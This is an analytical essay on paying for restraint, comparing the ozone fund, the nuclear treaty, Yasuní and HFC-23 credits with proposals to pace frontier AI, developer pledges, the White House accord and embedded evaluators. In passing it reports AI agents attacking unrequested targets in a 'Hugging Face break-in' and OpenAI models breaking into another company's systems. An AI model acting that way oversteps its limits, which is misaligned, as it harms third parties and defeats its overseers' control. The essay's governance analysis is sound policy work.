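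Donors are less generous now. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, but only $360 million of that was new money, with the rest left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion or more, according to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* puts the previous three-year budget at just under $1 billion, the largest ever. Recipients have so far kept their commitments. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets for HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals.

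### Reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty sets no monetary value or deadline for either benefit.

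In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also reduced their need for a bomb.

One weakness is that the payment can help a country do what it has promised not to do. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, and civilian programmes train engineers whom a weapons programme would need. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Inspectors can also miss undeclared activity. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered its full extent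 only after the 1991 Gulf War.

North Korea, also a member of the treaty, agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The reactors fell years behind schedule, which gave North Korea grounds for complaint, and the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

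India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008, the countries that export nuclear technology nevertheless exempted it from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade. India thus received the treaty's main reward while keeping its weapons, which made staying out of the treaty look less disadvantageous to other countries.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil alone

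In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, part of the Amazon rainforest, if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion over thirteen years, about half of what the government expected to earn from the oil. Ecuador estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would prevent 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, so it was asking for about $9 a tonne. The United Nations Development Programme managed the trust fund for the payments, and contributors would get their money back if Ecuador drilled.

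When Correa cancelled the offer in 2013, he reported that only $13.3 million had arrived, or 0.37% of the sum. Drilling began, and the first oil flowed in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, with no foreign payment on offer. The government has been slow to close the wells.

The price was not obviously too high, but every country could free ride on the others' payments, and no assurance contract bound contributors together. Germany, at first one of the strongest supporters, declined in 2010 to pay into the fund, partly because it feared that other oil producers would make similar demands. Donors also had to trust every future Ecuadorian government not to drill, because the oil would keep its value and a refund would be small compared with the income from drilling.

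### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. By the official measure at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 warmed the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and earn one carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they avoided emitting. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own targets.

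A factory whose waste gas came to 3% of its refrigerant output earned 351 credits (0.03 × 11,700) for each tonne of refrigerant it made. At €10 a credit, that was €3,510, more than the refrigerant sold for. Michael Wara, writing in Nature in 2007, estimated that credits worth €4.7 billion would pay for work that cost about €100 million.

The organisers had foreseen some of this and limited the credits to existing factories and past levels of production. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that Russian plants in a related scheme, where such limits had lapsed, raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more of it earned more credits. The European Union stopped accepting credits for HFC-23 in 2013, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. Global HFC-23 emissions still reached a record in 2018. At the November 2026 meeting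 on the Montreal Protocol, members were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23 than countries' reports implied, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### What carries over to AI

| Bargain | Could others measure the act? | Did payment follow proof? | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Yes, tonnes made and used | Largely, in instalments | Loss of trade with members |
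| Nuclear treaty | Partly, declared material only | No | Limits on nuclear trade, waived for India |
| Yasuní | Yes, whether Ecuador drilled | No, though refundable | None |
| HFC-23 credits | Yes, tonnes destroyed | Yes | None |

The ozone fund is the only one of the four with all three features. The HFC-23 scheme shows that measurement and payment after proof are not enough, because factories could increase the harm they were paid to remove. The ozone fund gave factories less reason to do that, since it paid roughly what a change cost and the factory closed at the end.

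Chips and large training runs are the closest AI equivalent of tonnes of CFCs. An inspector can count them, but the count measures how much a developer is holding back and reveals little about whether its systems are safe. Paying for safety directly could repeat the HFC-23 mistake. If a fund paid developers for each dangerous behaviour they removed from a model, a developer could train the model carelessly and then charge for the repairs, while a careful developer would earn nothing. A flat payment that covers the cost of meeting a common standard is safer.

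Payment after proof is also harder to arrange. A demolished CFC factory is expensive to rebuild, so the fund could pay once. A developer that postpones a training run can still go ahead next month, perhaps at lower cost, just as Ecuador could still drill for its oil. The payments would have to continue for as long as the developer held back, and the payer would need to be as dependable as the developer.

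Exclusion from trade might be the easiest feature to copy, since a handful of companies design and make advanced AI chips. A country that refused limits could lose access to those chips. But this is a much weaker threat to the country leading in AI than to those behind it, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. China is also building its own supply.

The biggest difference is the size of the sums. The ozone fund was cheap because substitutes existed and chemical companies could profit from selling them, whereas a developer that gives up a lead in AI has no substitute for it. All the money pledged to the ozone fund in about 35 years is less than 2% of $310 billion, Jones's lower estimate of what the United States should spend on AI safety each year. That estimate covers the cost of safety work but not compensation for giving up a lead.

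### Sharing AI's benefits in exchange for accepting limits

Subsidies from one government cannot bind developers in another country. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what states could offer each other. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI. Much of the interest in benefit sharing comes from concern about poverty and dependence on foreign technology. But a leading state could also make the benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules, so that they serve as compensation.

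The report distinguishes three things a state or company could share: the means of developing AI (such as chips, data and expertise), access to finished systems, and money.

Chips resemble the reactors of the nuclear bargain, since a recipient could use them to build the systems it had agreed not to build. Access to AI systems over the internet is safer for the giver, which can monitor use and cut off access after a breach. It therefore suits agreements that compensate the recipient only after proof of compliance. The giver's control also makes this access less attractive to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and a government might hesitate to run its hospitals on a system that a foreign power could switch off during a trade dispute. Money leaves the recipient the most freedom, but a promise to share future profits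 is only as reliable as the company or state that makes it.

A payment also has to be something the recipient would not get anyway. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the report, point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling fast. A country that can already buy a good model cheaply will not accept many restrictions in exchange for one. The offer becomes more valuable if developers keep their best systems private, although the country may then resent having to accept that secrecy as part of the deal.

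Clare and colleagues also suggest that benefit sharing could make a race between states less intense, as prize sharing does in Tan's model. This works only if the loser believes it will be paid. A state with a decisive military and economic advantage might have nothing to fear from breaking its word, so the loser would want part of the payment early, in a form the winner could not take back.

Poorer countries have reason to be cautious about benefit-sharing schemes. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that earlier schemes had mixed results and rarely shifted power. In global health, countries that supplied genetic material for research usually did not receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij propose that poorer countries find their own sources of bargaining power. India, for instance, is OpenAI's second-largest market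 and could make demands in return for access to Indian customers.

Most countries that would receive shared benefits are not close to building frontier AI, so they would give up little by accepting limits now. Their agreement would help prevent developers from moving to places without rules, but it would leave open what the United States or China would want in return for slowing down.

### A verified slowdown between the United States and China

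The most detailed answer so far is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its "Plan A", the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction. Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

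Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and power use, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI roughly matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Other countries agree to the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

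The deal is designed for two governments that expect each other to cheat. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The necessary monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's computing power, a threat the paper calls mutually assured compute destruction.

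This plan fits the ozone model much better than a promise to be safe would. Inspectors count chips, and countries outside the deal cannot buy them. The payments to other countries are also explicit. But between the two main parties, the plan relies mostly on each side's fear of the race.

### Why either side would sign

The AI Futures Project argues that China has reason to sign because it shares many of America's worries and is behind in AI, so an agreement that enforced a tie would improve its position. This is a reasonable argument for why a follower would sign, but the leader would need a different reason.

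A payment can lead the country ahead in an AI race to prefer an enforced tie at a lower perceived risk of disaster, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that each country values winning the race at 10, losing it at 2, an enforced tie at 6 and a disaster at 0. If the United States is sure that it would win a race that did not end in disaster, it prefers the tie only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 40%. If winning were worth 60, the risk would have to exceed 90%. With winning worth 10, a transfer of 2 from China would make the tie worth 8 to the United States and lower the required risk to 20%. China would still get 4 from the tie, at least twice what it expects from the race.

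Both may also expect to win. Each would then refuse a tie at any risk of disaster below 40%, and neither would pay the other. If they agreed that their chances were even, each would expect 6 from a race without a disaster, and any risk of one would make the tie better. So when both expect to win, the obstacle is their disagreement about who is ahead, which money cannot easily resolve.

Critics have raised both problems. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes commentators who think that China would reject a deal that left it behind and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there may be no agreement that both countries would prefer to a race. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer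 weaker AI under their own control. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres would itself be a disadvantage.

The reply to this objection is strongest on China and weakest on the United States. One co-author has conceded that a China that was catching up would have less reason to sign, but noted that the United States would then have more. The numbers above support this, provided that both governments notice the change. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the American government adopts the recommended policy. He argues that the right policy is worth recommending even to an audience that will probably ignore it. That is a fair defence of a recommendation, but it doesn't address what an American president who expected to win would want in return. Zvi replies to sceptics that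 many peace treaties contained concessions that looked impossible until the day they were signed, and that governments adopted measures during the Covid pandemic that would have seemed absurd weeks earlier.

### Keeping the deal alive

Arms-control agreements often end early. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. This is the main reason the plan doesn't call for a permanent halt. The goal is to finish the safety research before the deal collapses.

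The deal could also make its own collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the plan holds back software improvements while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal failed in 2040, developers would resume the race with about 10,000 times the computing power they had at the start. The disagreement payoff, which is what each side gets if the deal fails, therefore falls every year. That gives both sides a stronger reason to stay in, but it also lets the side that fears a collapse less demand better terms.

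The threat to destroy each other's chips is supposed to prevent this, because neither side could race without them. The threat depends on both sides recognising a serious breach. That is harder than recognising a missile launch, which shows up on radar, because experts could argue for months over whether a training run had broken the rules. The plan has no fixed procedure for settling such disputes and leaves them to case-by-case negotiation. It describes even this arrangement, in which both sides can see each other's research, as a large improvement on the present.

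Zvi quotes a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that might be easier to sign. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and on what they would do if enough of them appeared. Both sides could accept without payment from the other, because those who think the danger is exaggerated expect never to have to act, while those who fear it expect the signs to appear. Zvi doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already passed several supposed red lines in AI almost without discussion. Buterin's idea would therefore need deposits or penalties, fixed while both sides still expected to be proved right.

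## What AI developers have promised and done

Since 2018, AI developers have made pledges, signed letters and joined a White House accord. Some of these promises apply whatever rivals do, while others take effect only if a rival acts first. No frontier developer has publicly put up money it would lose by breaking a promise to slow down, or publicly offered to pay a rival to slow down.

### Promises by single companies

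In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A leading project that believed this promise would have less need to hurry and could expect a strong rival's help.

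The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough or careful enough. By September 2026, the commentator Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, citing its two consecutive profitable quarters and upcoming public offering in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

In July 2023 OpenAI also promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. The following year Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received that much. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had moved to Anthropic. The company suffered bad publicity and lost some senior staff, but faced no penalty.

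In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

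Tan's model supports this reasoning, since a pause prevents nothing if the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. In Gan's model, however, one developer's restraint still brings part of the benefit of joint restraint. Whichever model is more accurate, the episode exposed a weakness of unilateral pledges, because Anthropic could easily rewrite its promise.

In June Anthropic informally pledged to slow down if other developers verifiably did. Because the pledge is conditional, it avoids the objection to pausing alone, but Anthropic gives up nothing until a rival slows down.

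### The July letter and the September calls

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

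The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down. It may still be useful if developers would slow down when they expected others to do the same, because each can now see how many people at rival companies share its worries. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

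On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

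Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but the limits on progress depended on other companies and governments. Amodei also said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, and did not mean halting training.

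Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Berkowitz noted that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether one of them had broken the agreement.

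### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

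None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much computing power it may use, so although the accord makes developers easier to check, it does not require joint restraint. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

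Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. According to the text, Congress might later turn the steps into law.

AI developers have made safety commitments to the US government before. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from a further group that September (White House fact sheet, 2023). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August, the leading developers accepted a voluntary framework for government review, but the administration did not plan to publish it (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders cannot hold companies to the framework's terms if they cannot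 read them.

The September accord became more specific in December, when the six companies accepted dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
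| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

A missed date will be easier to spot than a failure to be careful. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor in December and still release several models before the first audit is finished.

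### What breaking a promise would cost

None of these pledges, letters or accords contains compensation, a deposit or a financial penalty. The losses from breaking them are mostly indirect.

| Promise | Kind | What its maker would lose by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Conditional on a rival's progress | Reputation |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Unilateral | Reputation, some senior staff |
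| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–2026 | Unilateral | Reputation |
| Anthropic's June statement, 2026 | Conditional on others slowing down | Reputation, and the restraint of any rival that had slowed |
| Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators, 2026 | Unilateral | Reputation, outside support for its safety claims |
| White House accord, 2026 | Joint and voluntary | Goodwill in Washington |
| California's transparency law, 2025 | Imposed | Up to $1 million per violation |

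The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework can face a fine. The maximum fine is tiny for an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Reputation matters more in this industry than the table may suggest, because the few thousand researchers that developers compete for can choose where they work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this pressure but suspects that some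 candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in. The pressure also works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A developer might adopt a popular testing procedure to attract staff, but it would be unlikely to give up its lead to do so.

### Costs that developers have borne

OpenAI has acted as well as made promises. In August it paused part of its training, and on 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, Sam Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". He had already said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

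These costs are evidence of commitment only if a developer that cared solely about profit would have avoided them. OpenAI had strong selfish reasons for caution. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, it faced a class action over the incident, and another escape could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws. OpenAI also delayed its share sale rather than cancelling it, so it can still sell the shares later.

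The timing also suggests self-interest. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the break-in, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. The company took the expensive precautions after an accident that embarrassed it, which would be too late if the accident were an irreversible disaster.

Self-interested restraint can still be reliable while the danger lasts, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the company. But it covers only harm that would also affect the developer. A better test of commitment would be a costly delay over a risk that fell mainly on outsiders, while rivals were not delaying. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not.

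### Amodei's plan for legislation

By 2026 Amodei was asking for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as other AI developers. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which the American government can ground. He proposed that independent testers check every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

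That plan dealt mainly with releases, so a developer could have kept a dangerous model to itself and used it to build the next one. The November essay therefore adds five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could also block risky training.

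Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of developers' liability for harm. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time.

A law solves the problem that defeated Anthropic's earlier pledge, because no developer has to move first. It also doesn't require unanimous consent, as a bargain does. But the plan offers no compensation to companies that would lose from it, so they have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

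### Slowing down while still earning

The law could instead make restraint less expensive. A week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government. The project's researchers call the options tentative. All four would slow AI development without shutting down products already on sale.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, under which companies would use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. They would keep earning revenue but could not train new models. The researchers see this as a stopgap, because companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

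A longer-lasting version would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for work on capabilities. A developer that now uses half its chips for research could sell some of that capacity instead.

This can do the job of a transfer. In the earlier example, developer A gets 6 from a race and 5 from joint restraint, so B has to pay A at least 1. Suppose each developer could earn an extra 1.5 by serving customers with the chips it no longer uses for training:

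| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 6.5, 9.5 | 3.5, 9 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 9, 2.5 | 6, 3 |

Joint restraint now leaves both better off than a race, without any payment between them. But A could still gain 2.5 by racing while B was Safe, so the rule would need inspectors and a penalty. The extra income would also probably shrink if every developer offered more capacity at once, because prices would fall and customers would receive part of the benefit.

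Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would enforce the safety share by requiring companies to publish the code and results from that share of their computing power, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies would keep their best secret methods out of the published experiments, which could make the research less useful. The share would start at about 5% and rise as the rules improved.

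Companies might also cheat through their customers. A friendly firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and send the data back. The proposal therefore bars developers from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

Another option would let companies use an AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Sceptics give up little by accepting this rule, because it barely slows companies if AI does little to speed up research. If AI speeds up research dramatically, the rule slows progress when the danger is greatest. With a fixed limit on computing power, most of the delay comes at lower levels of capability, where extra time is less valuable.

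In principle, the researchers prefer a direct limit on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The proposal's example is about 1% a month for each of three companies, which gives a combined chance of about 42% over 18 months, compared with the 75% the researchers assume for development at full speed. They acknowledge that this is enormous compared with the limit for aircraft, where regulators accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

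A risk limit would reward a company for any measure that made its systems safer, including expensive ones that did not slow it down. But it would depend on judgements that companies could lobby to change and that a government could use to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder but apply equally to everyone.

The AI Futures researchers want aggressive pacing to begin by roughly the time AI can fully automate programming, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin sooner, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately.

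### Competition law

American developers cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors that agree to limit what they produce. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to unsafe work.

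Payments could increase the legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company can break competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its medicine. If developer B paid developer A to postpone a model, a court might see the deal as similar.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They can both be right, because a company may delay its own model or admit evaluators without anyone's permission, while a binding promise between rivals to hold back, with or without payment, is much riskier legally. Felstead's proposal that Congress or regulators specify which agreements are lawful would reduce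 that risk.

Competitors can lawfully lobby the government together for a rule that restrains them all, but this exposes them to the suspicion that they want the rule for their own benefit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September calls by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

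There are good grounds for suspicion. Audits and safety teams cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and a slower race makes it harder for followers to overtake the leader. Karpf observes that the company calling for restraint was in the lead and about to sell shares. The August framework gives the strongest grounds, because large developers helped settle rules that the public could not read, and smaller developers were unhappy about it.

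Amodei's proposals look less like an incumbent's attempt to protect itself. His June plan applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare small companies. He also opposes a single weak federal law and reduced liability, both of which an incumbent seeking protection would want. Anthropic gave evaluators access before any law required it. None of this proves pure motives, but a rule can be good for the public even if it also suits the company that proposes it. The important test is whether the rule burdens the leader at least as much as its rivals. The AI Futures Project's proposal for fixed shares of computing power does well on this test, because a company with ten times as many chips would have to divert ten times as many.

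### Developers outside the deal

The accord covers six American companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

The AI Futures researchers estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. That would leave time for a limited slowdown, and the United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies and cannot be sure of keeping a breakthrough secret, so a pause spent on improving security might even lengthen the lead.

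These estimates support only a short delay, even though they come from people who favour pacing. A longer one would need an agreement with China like the one *AI 2040* describes. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But nobody has offered to compensate the United States for giving up some of its lead, and Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

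Amodei suggests starting with the agreements that require each side to give up the least, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction while leaving each side able to deter the other.

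### What investors expect

Investors have put money into AI companies hoping for enormous growth, and a developer that slows down may disappoint them. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) remarked in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very concerned about AI, but not concerned enough to delay the sale of shares.

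A company that sells shares can still exercise restraint, because investors also lose money when a product causes a disaster. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its chatbots could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Managers can therefore justify caution to shareholders, at least for harms that would end in court. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient, because the company's interests and the public's do not fully match. Investors would accept a rule that applied to all developers more easily than a promise by one company, since the rule would not drive customers to a competitor.

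### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators are the main answer to the verification problem, and Amodei calls them the key to checking any promise about pace. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. This kind of openness helps sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations, which let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could weaken the arrangement, because rivals need to learn about a breach while they can still respond.

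Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR can say publicly that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. If the developers had posted deposits, a report from METR could determine whether they got the money back.
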